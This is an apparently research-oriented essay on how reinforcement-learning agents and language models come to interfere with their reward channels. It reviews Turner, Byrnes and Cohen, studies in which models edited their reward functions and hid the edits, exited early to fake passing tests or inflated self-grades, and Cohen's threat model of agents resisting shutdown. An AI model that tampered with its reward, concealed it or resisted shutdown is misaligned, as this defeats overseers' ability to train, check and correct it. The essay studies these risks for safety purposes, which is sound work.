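Convergence theorems seem to predict that agents will end up like this. Turner's example is value iteration, a planning method that carries the value of a distant reward back, state by state, to the agent's current state. If an enormously rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, the best policy is to cross the world and take it.

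Turner replies that a real agent need not try the drug. An agent that tried every action once would soon kill itself, much as the "Try Everything" lemma implies, so real agents won't explore that thoroughly. He concludes that their learning algorithms won't make them explore interference either.

That last step doesn't follow, because incomplete exploration removes the guarantee that the agent will discover interference but doesn't make discovery unlikely. An agent can leave almost everything untried and still try the one action that matters. R-max, for example, leaves most of a flat unexplored but makes 26 idle moves to test a curtain.

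Turner also denies that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that seek reward. Suppose a robot earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the flat. Training favours reaching the goal, or approaching red things, as strongly as it favours collecting reward. Turner expects agents to learn to pursue something that coincided with reward in training. He accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, so he doesn't rule out agents that do.

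In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which don't learn a model of the environment. He agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise reward across all computable environments, would interfere with its reward, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like it.

### An early accident, and what a language model has read

Turner considers an agent that presses its reward button by accident early in training. He doesn't dispute that the update would make the agent likelier to press it again. He proposes keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do. He compares this to parents keeping cocaine away from their children until they can understand addiction. He expects that by then the agent will care about something else, such as putting rubbish away, and will leave the button alone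 because pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead.

This advice is for designers, and it implies that an agent that can reach the button may well learn to press it. Designers also have to know every route to the reward channel. They can mount a button high on a wall, but the cleaning robot carries its sensor with it, and two trials at the curtain were enough to make blocking the beam look like the best option.

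In 2022 Turner also saw no particular reason for an agent to think about reward early in training. He pointed out that an agent that puts rubbish away in a blue room could just as well come to act for the sake of blue walls. He revised this view in 2025, writing that he hadn't understood that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, would make thoughts about reward possible from the start of reinforcement learning. Training on human ratings might well reinforce those thoughts, and he now says the question is empirical.

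The revision weakens the argument from exploration considerably. Pretraining may have included text about graders, tests and reward functions, so a model can generate a plan to interfere with its reward before it has ever been rewarded for doing so.

### Agents that avoid the experience on purpose

In the discussion of Turner's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that a capable agent might choose not to explore. Suppose the cleaning robot has come to value clean floors and understands its sensor and its own training. It can predict that a few readings of 50 grams would change what it wants and make it stop cleaning, so it stays away from the curtain, as Byrnes stays away from highly addictive drugs.

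For this to work, the robot has to care about clean floors, and understand enough to protect that interest, before it first blocks the beam. A robot exploring early in training doesn't yet have that interest or understanding, and an exploration bonus would reward it for going where it hadn't been.

Another participant objected that incomplete exploration leads an agent to value the task instead of the reward only if the two match perfectly in practice. Otherwise, a policy of doing whatever earns reward tends to outscore a policy of doing the task, and training will favour it over time. For example, if the robot's sensor counted fluff at twice its true weight, a robot that cared about the reading would sweep fluff first and earn slightly more every day, without going near the curtain.

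A further comment argued that deliberate avoidance is plausible if reward and task diverge only when the agent seizes the whole reward channel, because the agent then has only one thing to avoid. The comment found it less plausible if small discrepancies turn up everywhere, as they do when people rate a model's answers and the model can nearly always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes replied that other features of training, such as penalties that favour some kinds of policy over others, can outweigh a slightly higher reward.

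If training compares whole policies at the end of each episode and keeps those that earned the most reward, an agent that wants to preserve its values should instead collect as much reward as it can, by interference if necessary. Byrnes had in mind agents that plan with a model and learn continually as they act, so that each reward strengthens whatever the agent has just been doing. His suggestion therefore applies to a different kind of agent from those Turner's essay covers.

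In a later post, *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers designers who deliberately connect the reward to a button so that the agent will work for presses. He thinks this is a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable agent would seize the button, but his account of how the agent comes to want presses is relevant to how agents discover reward interference. The agent has to experience actual presses before its value estimates change, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. A few presses should be enough, since one good meal at a restaurant is enough to make a person plan a return visit. Byrnes adds that the designers should make any curiosity reward weaker than the button's reward, or switch it off, so that the two don't compete. Curiosity could therefore help an agent find the button but later distract it from pressing.

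### A test that a rational agent would run

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent can discover reward interference without stumbling on it by chance. They argue that an agent can never tell from its data whether a reward is information about something its designers want or is itself what they want.

Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

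- Under the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box.
- Under the proximal hypothesis, reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The agent can tell the two hypotheses apart by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, an agent that maximises reward has reason to control what the camera sees.

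The cleaning robot can work out whether such a test is worth the trouble. Suppose it is in the kitchen, four idle moves from the curtain, and has never blocked the beam. If reward follows the dust it removes, blocking the beam will earn nothing, and the robot will have to make four moves back. If reward follows the sensor, it will earn 50 grams per step for as long as it stays. With γ at 0.9, sweeping the kitchen for ever is worth 30, and starting nine steps late costs 18.4. Going to the curtain and staying there is worth 328 if reward follows the sensor, a gain of 298. The test therefore pays if the robot gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of more than

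18.4 / (18.4 + 298) ≈ 6%

A more farsighted robot, with γ at 0.99, needs a probability of only 0.6%. With γ at 0.5 it needs 96%.

This calculation includes no exploration bonus. The robot explores because it expects the information to lead to more reward, as a Bayes-optimal agent does. Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had become confident enough in the delusion box, and the test shows how an agent might become that confident. But the robot needs a model of the world in which its sensor appears as an object, and a table of Q-values contains no such model.

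### The assumptions and where they fail

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It isn't strongly biased in advance against the proximal hypothesis.
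4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test. The other two concern what the agent does next, as it tries to secure its reward against anything that could interrupt it, including people who want to switch the agent off. Cohen concludes that this would be fatal for humanity.

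He also describes agents to which the argument doesn't apply. His own pessimistic agent doesn't seek information in the ordinary rational way. An agent that has only ever played chess would probably dismiss the proximal hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory of computers and memory cells. The test isn't worthwhile for a short-sighted agent, like the robot with γ at 0.5, and an agent that has stopped learning can't benefit from it. Designers could also seal an agent and its operator in a room for the length of an episode.

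Cohen doubts that developers will adopt such designs unless they are trying to avoid this problem. He estimates a 5% chance that the assumption about rational learning will fail for at least nine in ten very advanced agents from other developers, and a 3% chance for each of the assumptions about bias and cheap tests. These estimates are personal judgements, not based on measurements, and he deliberately tilted them towards optimism.

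One of the podcast's interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adjust its hypothesis to "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button that cancels it". He added that enough such complications might make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to take seriously, and that he would like people to study this.

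The main dispute is over the first assumption, on which Cohen responds to Turner's side. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must guess what earns reward in each game, test its guesses and act on the results, which he regards as deliberate reward optimisation. Once the agent learned that this works, it would try it elsewhere. Most people don't chase reward at all costs, but Cohen rejects the comparison with them because people have innate drives that they didn't learn from reward.

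Critics answered that an agent can investigate where reward comes from without wanting it. A player who uses the score to learn a game may have no interest in a score obtained by cheating. Their goal is something like the score they would have received if they hadn't cheated, and putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera doesn't rule out that goal. Cohen replied that an agent that learns from reward what success is, and then pursues success, optimises reward whatever its deeper motive.

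This settles the question only for agents that treat every reward they receive, including rewards that follow the test, as evidence of what to pursue. An algorithm that plans to maximise predicted reward does this by design, but a policy trained with PPO might not, so the two sides are partly describing different kinds of agent.

### Tampering after practice with smaller cheats

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a language model in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. The early ones rewarded sycophancy, such as echoing a user's political views. A later one let the model alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. The paper then tested the model in an environment it had never been trained in, where it had access to a version of its own code and could edit the function that computed its reward.

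The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in seven of these it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. General harmlessness training did not significantly change the rate. Training the model not to be sycophantic reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

The model had been rewarded for smaller cheats, and it could infer from the code in front of it that editing its reward would work too. It didn't discover this by trial, since it had never been rewarded for such an edit. The researchers had also told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic thinks a model must know it is in training even to consider tampering. In June 2024, when Claude 3 was its production model, the company made no claims about how models behave in realistic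 settings.

A rate of one in 730 is low for a deployed product but high for a training run. If reinforcement learning had continued in the final environment, a batch of 1,000 attempts would have had about a 75% chance of containing at least one successful edit for the algorithm to reinforce. For the model without the earlier training, whose true rate is probably below one in 33,000, the chance would have been at most about 3%. Practice with smaller cheats can therefore make the first interference happen sooner, even without an exploration bonus.

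### Hacks in production training

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment with coding environments from the company's real training runs. They chose environments in which a model could cheat, for example by making the program exit early with a success code so that the tests appear to pass. Such cheating interferes with the process that produces the reward.

The researchers first told the model about such hacks, either in synthetic documents added to its training data or in its instructions. The model then learned to use them during reinforcement learning, and went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. The experiment is good evidence about what happens once a model has started to cheat. But because the researchers supplied the idea, it is weak evidence about how soon a model would find the hacks unaided.

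### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, come closer to testing discovery by trial. They begin with a proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an interfering action that always earns 1 is available in every state, and no honest action earns more than r on average. Then interfering now is worth at least 1 − r more than acting honestly now, whatever the discount factor. A model that sets its own grade meets these conditions, but the cleaning robot doesn't, because it has to travel to the curtain.

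They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model answered and earned an external score.
- In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but still earned the external score.
- In the self-grading condition, its grade was its reward.

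The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, compares each reward with a running average. If the average is 0.7, the update makes an output more likely when the model grades itself 0.9 and less likely when it grades itself 0.5, so grades drift upwards. The update applies to the answer as well as the grade, so a bad answer with a high grade also becomes more likely.

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. In the honest condition, the gap was still about 0.55 on summaries but close to zero or negative on the other tasks.

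More than half of the inflation on summaries thus appeared without any incentive. Some of that may come from the scoring method, which measures overlap with a reference text, so a good summary that uses different words can score low. The remaining inflation, about 0.37, is the effect of controlling the reward and includes any loss of accuracy as well as higher grades.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and training left the skill mostly intact.

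The grading prompt was the same in both conditions, so the models couldn't have learned from it whether the grade counted. The extra inflation must have come from experience of the reward. Discovering that inflation paid off required hardly any exploration, because the researchers asked for a grade in every round and a high one was always a single step away, as in a bandit problem. The experiment shows that reward can easily reinforce interference that the model already samples, but it leaves open whether a model would find interference that takes a long sequence of unusual steps.

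Africa and Ting also mention a robotic gripper from 2017 that learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. Nobody had given the gripper information about cameras, so trial and error can find at least some physical tricks. This is gaming by Leike and colleagues' definition, because the gripper arranged the scene without altering the camera's signal.

Separating the grade from the reward removed most of the inflation on clear tasks, but Africa and Ting doubt that this would be enough for more capable models. Such a model might infer that its grades affect whether people trust it, deploy it or use its outputs as training data, and could then inflate them on purpose even if high grades had never earned it reward.

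## Directed and random exploration compared on finding reward interference

A model that sets its own grade is one step away from interference, and almost any kind of exploration will find that step. The cleaning robot has to make several moves before the curtain covers its sensor, so its exploration method matters more. But discovering interference involves four separate events:

1. The agent takes the interfering action.
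2. It observes the extra reward.
3. It learns to repeat the action.
4. It still prefers the action after any exploration bonus has faded.

### How exploration affects each event

The exploration method has the most influence on the first event. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the interfering action by chance. R-max and bonuses based on state-action counts steer the agent toward actions it has rarely tried in a given state. Pseudo-counts and random network distillation fall in between, since they may lead the robot to the curtain but don't encourage drawing it.

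The second event depends mostly on the environment, though an agent that stops testing too early can miss the extra reward. Suppose the curtain covers the beam only one time in ten. If R-max treats a pair as known after ten trials, it has a 35% chance of recording ten failures. It plans from those ten trials alone, so it would never correct the error. An epsilon-greedy agent with a constant ε would keep trying, though it would need ten times as long on average as it would with a reliable curtain.

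The third event depends on the learning algorithm. R-max plans with a model, so once the model includes the high reading, the next round of planning raises the value of every move that leads to the curtain. Q-learning first raises only the value of the last move, and the agent has to come back before the values of earlier moves rise too.

The difficulty with the fourth event is telling whether the robot repeats an action for the novelty bonus or for the reward. In the earlier example, the robot's bonus for nudging a curtain was 20/√n grams. The kitchen was three moves away. Counting the small bonuses for those moves and for sweeping, going back was worth as much as earning about 2.6 grams per step at the curtain. Nudging earned nothing besides the bonus, so the robot left after about 60 nudges, when the bonus fell below 2.6. If each nudge also made the sensor register 2 grams, the robot would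 stay until the bonus fell below 0.6, after about 1,100 nudges. If each nudge registered 50 grams, it would never leave. An observer who saw only the first thousand nudges couldn't tell the 2-gram case from the 50-gram case without switching off the bonus.

A bonus can also hide the preference. A robot that earns a large curiosity reward from a television may ignore a curtain that it would return to if the curiosity reward stopped. An epsilon-greedy agent has no bonus, so its usual behaviour is a better guide to what it has learned about the reward.

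### How long the first event takes

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the first event. An agent with four actions has settled on a policy for its task. To interfere with its reward, the agent must make k particular departures from that policy in a row, and only the last earns extra reward. The agent has one chance per episode to complete the sequence.

With ε at 0.1, each departure has a probability of 0.1/4 = 0.025, so the agent needs an average of 40^k episodes. The count-based agent is in the same environment, which has 10,000 state-action pairs with predictable effects. It tries one new pair per episode for as long as it can reach one, so it needs at most 10,000 episodes, whatever k is.

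| Departures needed (k) | Average episodes, ε = 0.1 | Average episodes, ε = 0.01 | Average episodes, uniformly random | Most episodes, count-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 400 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 64 million | 64 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 2.56 million | 25.6 billion | 256 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 102 million | 10 trillion | 1,024 | 10,000 |

With ε at 0.1, the crossover is between two and three departures from the agent's normal behaviour. Random exploration may well be faster when interference is close to that behaviour, because the count-based agent spends episodes on everything else it hasn't tried. The comparison slightly favours random exploration because it uses the average for random exploration but the maximum for the count-based agent. If the count-based agent is equally likely to reach the interfering pair at any point in its order, it needs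 about 5,000 episodes on average.

Training runs are also finite. In a million episodes, the epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 is almost certain to make three departures in a row at least once, but it has a 32% chance of making four and a 1% chance of making five.

Learning to repeat the sequence adds little to these times. Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, needs five departures, and each episode ends immediately after the interference. The first success raises only the Q-value of the fifth move. The agent then needs another 2.56 million episodes on average to repeat the first four moves by chance, then 64,000 to repeat the first three, and so on. If one success gives each move the highest Q-value, learning to repeat the sequence takes about 2.6 million episodes, compared with 102 million to complete it by chance the first time.

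### What moves the crossover

The value of ε strongly affects how often random exploration completes a long sequence. Designers often start training with ε near 1 and lower it later. If the five-move sequence starts at the beginning of an episode, an agent acting purely at random completes it about ten times in 10,000 episodes on average, compared with about 0.01 times in a million episodes at ε = 0.1. An agent may therefore be more likely to complete a long sequence by chance before it has learned its task than at any later time.

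The average wait is also shorter when the five-move sequence can begin at more steps in an episode. If it can begin at any of 1,000 steps, the wait at ε = 0.1 falls from 102 million episodes to about 100,000.

For the count-based agent, the crossover depends on the size of the environment, and moves by one departure with every fortyfold increase in the number of state-action pairs. With a million pairs instead of 10,000, epsilon-greedy exploration could also be faster for three departures, but not for four.

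The count-based agent can need far fewer episodes than its maximum if it tries the nearest untried pairs first. Suppose the states form a tree, with every sequence of moves leading to a different state. From one starting point, the agent needs at most 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 episodes to try everything up to five moves away. But an agent that acts uniformly at random from the same point needs only 1,024 on average to find a particular five-move sequence. A record of past trials therefore doesn't help much in a tree, and the directed agent beats the epsilon-greedy one mainly because it more readily departs from its policy five times in a row.

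The record becomes useful when many sequences lead back to the same states. A five-step version of the combination lock has only 20 pairs to try and opens within 16 attempts.

Random exploration doesn't have to choose each move independently. Go-Explore, for example, tends to repeat its previous action. With four actions available, this would give it about a 21% chance of making a particular move five times in a row, compared with 0.1% for independent random choices. But its chance of making a particular sequence of five moves, each different from the one before, would be only about one in 164 million. This kind of exploration would therefore be much better suited to driving straight at a curtain than to working a latch.

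Rewards along the way help the epsilon-greedy agent most, much as a short effective horizon does. If each of the five departures raises the reading a little, that agent needs only about 235 episodes in total. If a departure instead makes the robot lose some dust, a random draw picks it just as often, but an agent that plans with a bonus weighs the loss and may not make the departure.

Noise mostly slows the directed agent. If the state includes a random number with 1,000 possible values, a simple count treats 10,000 pairs as 10 million, and epsilon-greedy exploration could be faster for up to four departures. An agent with a prediction-error bonus can lose any share of its time to the noisy-TV problem. If it spends 90% of its exploratory episodes at the television, the maximum of 10,000 episodes becomes about 100,000 on average, which isn't enough to change the result for five departures.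 If it spends all of them there, it never gets to the curtain.

It is hard to know how many unusual moves real cases of interference require. Everitt and colleagues distinguish sensory errors, such as a shower short-circuiting a house robot's reward sensor, from cases where an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel. A house robot might walk into a shower after one or two unusual moves, but hijacking a protected channel probably takes many more, unless the agent can work out the sequence by reasoning.

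### What happens in the long run

Given unlimited time, a constant ε has an advantage because the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often in a finite environment without traps. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can sometimes learn its true rewards, and their proof includes a limit on how long a purely random agent takes to do so.

If D is the diameter, some policy reaches any given target state in D steps or fewer on average, so it arrives within 2D steps at least half the time. An agent choosing at random among A actions copies that policy for 2D steps with probability 1/A^(2D). In each stretch of 2D steps, it therefore reaches the target with probability at least 1/(2A^(2D)), and the average time is at most

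4D × A^(2D)

With four actions and a diameter of 5, this comes to about 21 million steps. The argument also applies to an epsilon-greedy agent, because it takes every action with probability at least ε/A, whatever it has learned. With ε at 0.1, A/ε = 40 replaces A, and the limit rises to about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps. Most environments need far less time, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

R-max may never visit some state-action pairs, such as the untried action seven idle moves from the kitchen. MBIE-EB can also leave pairs unvisited, because it gives an untried pair the same maximum value. Dyna-Q+ is directed too, but it doesn't have this limit, because its bonus for a pair keeps growing the longer the pair goes untried.

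Traps weaken the guarantee for random exploration. Suppose one departure sends the robot down the stairs for good, while interference takes three. At each opportunity, the chance of falling is 1/40 and the chance of interfering is 1/64,000, so the robot falls first about 1,600 times out of 1,601. R-max's optimism would also favor testing the stairs. If the designers put the robot back after each episode, it loses only the rest of the episode in which it falls.

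### Exploits that exploring agents have found

Both directed and undirected methods have found bugs in Atari games. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks with an evolution strategy. This method makes random changes to a network's weights, plays the game with each altered version and adjusts the weights towards the versions that scored best. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, one network finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, the cubes started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

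This search was undirected because it kept no record of which actions it had tried, but the calculation above doesn't apply to it. Each altered network behaves consistently for a whole game, so one random change to the weights can produce a long series of unusual moves, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent needs a separate random choice for each one.

The uncertainty-guided tree search in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, a directed method, found the unlimited-reward bug in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is very hard for epsilon-greedy agents. But epsilon-greedy exploration was enough to find score exploits in the eight games that Bellemare and colleagues listed. This pattern fits the calculation, since exploits in easy games are close to normal play. The pattern is weak evidence about which method finds exploits sooner, because the games, learning algorithms and amounts of training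 all differ, and researchers are more likely to report a striking exploit than a search that found none.

These are also cases of reward gaming. The game's own code awarded the points, and the agents didn't alter that code or the memory that holds the score. Interference would require something like writing a new score from inside the game, as Leike and colleagues' hypothetical Super Mario World player does.

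### Forced exploration against a default answer

During reinforcement learning, language models usually explore by sampling from their own probabilities rather than by epsilon-greedy choice, so the unusual actions in a sequence are not independent. Suppose a model begins a plan to alter its score once in 1,000 attempts, and then carries out each of five steps with probability 0.9. It completes the plan about once in 1,700 attempts, rather than once in 102 million. Pretraining can therefore make a long sequence easy to find without any exploration bonus.

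Some hacks need even less exploration. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite search queries. Its reward was based on a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten results ranked the relevant documents. When they reproduced earlier methods, the models ended up copying the original query. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require several documents, the original queries scored 0.663, compared with 0.637 for queries rewritten by the untrained Qwen3-4B and 0.430 for those rewritten by the larger Qwen3-8B.

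Wang and colleagues call copying the query reward hacking. It isn't interference, because it doesn't change the score or how the score reaches the model. It is also a doubtful case of gaming, since the copied query retrieves useful documents. The model is stuck at a safe default, like the greedy robot that kept sweeping the hall forever.

They tried two ways of forcing the model to explore. First, they removed an instruction from earlier work that told the model to keep a query if it couldn't improve it, and encouraged it to try more strategies. Then they also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model returned the query unchanged. On HotpotQA the results were:

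| Training condition | Queries changed (%) | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Told to keep good queries | 50.9 | 0.671 |
| Encouraged to explore | 95.1 | 0.694 |
| Encouraged to explore, with penalty | 99.8 | 0.692 |

Most of the change came from the prompt. The penalty raised the share of changed queries slightly, while the retrieval score fell by 0.002, perhaps because some original queries were already the best available. The comparison includes no measure of variation between runs, so a difference that small may be chance. The penalty also applies only to exact copies, and a model could avoid it by changing one word, so 99.8% may overstate how often the model really tried to improve the query.

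The experiment is reasonable evidence that forced exploration can move a model away from a hack it already uses, but not that exploration protects against interference in general. Copying the query requires no departures from the default, so any exploration leads away from it. When the agent has never tried interference, the same push towards new actions would make it easier to find. The penalty also wasn't a novelty bonus, since it ignored how often the model had tried anything else.

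### Diversity rewards for language-model agents

*DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used rewards closer to count-based bonuses. Its language-model agent carries out household tasks and simple science experiments in text-based simulations, and can act in up to four identical copies of an environment at once. Besides a reward of 1 for success, the agent receives more for steps that don't repeat earlier actions or their results. A completely new step has a diversity score of 2. Repeating one earlier action in the same copy, with the same result, reduces the score to 1.8, because two of its components fall from 1 to 0.8.

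This score differs from the earlier bonuses in two ways. First, the counts start again with each task, so the reward for variety doesn't fade during training. Second, the training algorithm uses the score as a multiplier instead of adding it to the reward. It compares several attempts at the same task, then multiplies an attempt's advantage at each step by that step's diversity score if the attempt was better than average, or by 2 minus that score if it was worse. A new step therefore receives twice the usual reinforcement in an above-average attempt and no penalty in a below-average one.

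The diversity score has no effect if all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, so it gives the agent less incentive than R-max would to seek out untried actions for their own sake. But if a new action were wrongly recorded as a success while the other attempts failed, training would reinforce that action especially strongly.

Zhang and colleagues checked for one form of reward hacking, in which the agent takes too many parallel actions to collect diversity rewards. The agent didn't seem to do this. It averaged 2.25 actions per step early in training and 2.18 at the end, while its success rate rose from 88% to 96%. This is some evidence against that form of hacking, but the check has no comparison run without the diversity reward. It also doesn't test for interference, because the agent's commands act on objects in the simulated house or laboratory, for example by opening a container or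 picking something up, and not on the program that judges success.

A separate test removed both diversity rewards and kept the rest of the method. Success fell from 98.6% to 96.4% on familiar household tasks but rose from 97.8% to 98.5% on unfamiliar ones. The agents with diversity rewards repeated themselves less, so the rewards changed how they explored, but the effect on success was small and mixed.

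In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) reward exploration only when the information is likely to be useful. Their agents operate phones and desktop computers as well as text-based environments, and keep a written memory of what they have seen. A learned model estimates how well the memory supports success, both as it stands and with the newly observed state added. The exploratory reward is the larger of

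estimate for the current memory, and γ² × estimate with the new state added

With γ = 0.9, γ² is 0.81, so the new state has to raise the estimate by more than about 23% before it increases the reward. If the estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the discounted value is 0.567, so the reward stays at 0.6. With γ = 1, any rise in the estimate increases the reward.

Hua and colleagues found that a higher γ led to much longer attempts. On household tasks, the average rose from 12.4 steps at γ = 0.5 to 22.5 at 0.9 and 43.9 at 1. They described the longest attempts as over-exploration and chose γ = 0.9. Like the bonuses that did poorly on easy Atari games, this reward can distract an agent from its task even without reward interference.

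The exploratory reward was useful overall. Removing it reduced the smallest model's success on household tasks from 58.5% to 37.6%. Telling other agents to try alternatives in unfamiliar situations worked less well, and lowered success on phone tasks in eight of twelve combinations of model and training method. The better prompt in Wang and colleagues' study may therefore have helped because the default there was so conservative, not because more exploration is always better.

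Hua and colleagues' experiments measure task success and the amount of exploration, not reward hacking. The reward may have a weakness, because the agent writes the memory that the learned model scores. If the model scores some kinds of memory too highly, the agent could learn to write those instead of gathering useful information. That would be reward gaming, and it would become interference if the agent altered the model or the files that hold its scores. Such tampering is easier to imagine on a desktop computer than in a text game set in a kitchen.

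### Testing the exploration method alone

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with and without diversity rewards is close to what a direct test would need, because it changes the exploration reward and keeps the environment and learning algorithm the same. To measure how interference is discovered, researchers would also have to add an action that alters the reward channel, place it a known number of departures away from normal behaviour, and record the four events separately.

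Researchers could start simply, with Everitt and colleagues' 25-tile grid. They could let the agent enter the corrupt tile only after a fixed sequence of one to six moves, and have the same learner explore with a constant ε, a count-based bonus or a prediction-error bonus. They would need to test both short and long sequences, because the calculation above predicts that a different method will find the corrupt tile first in each case. They would also need to switch off the bonuses before measuring the fourth event.
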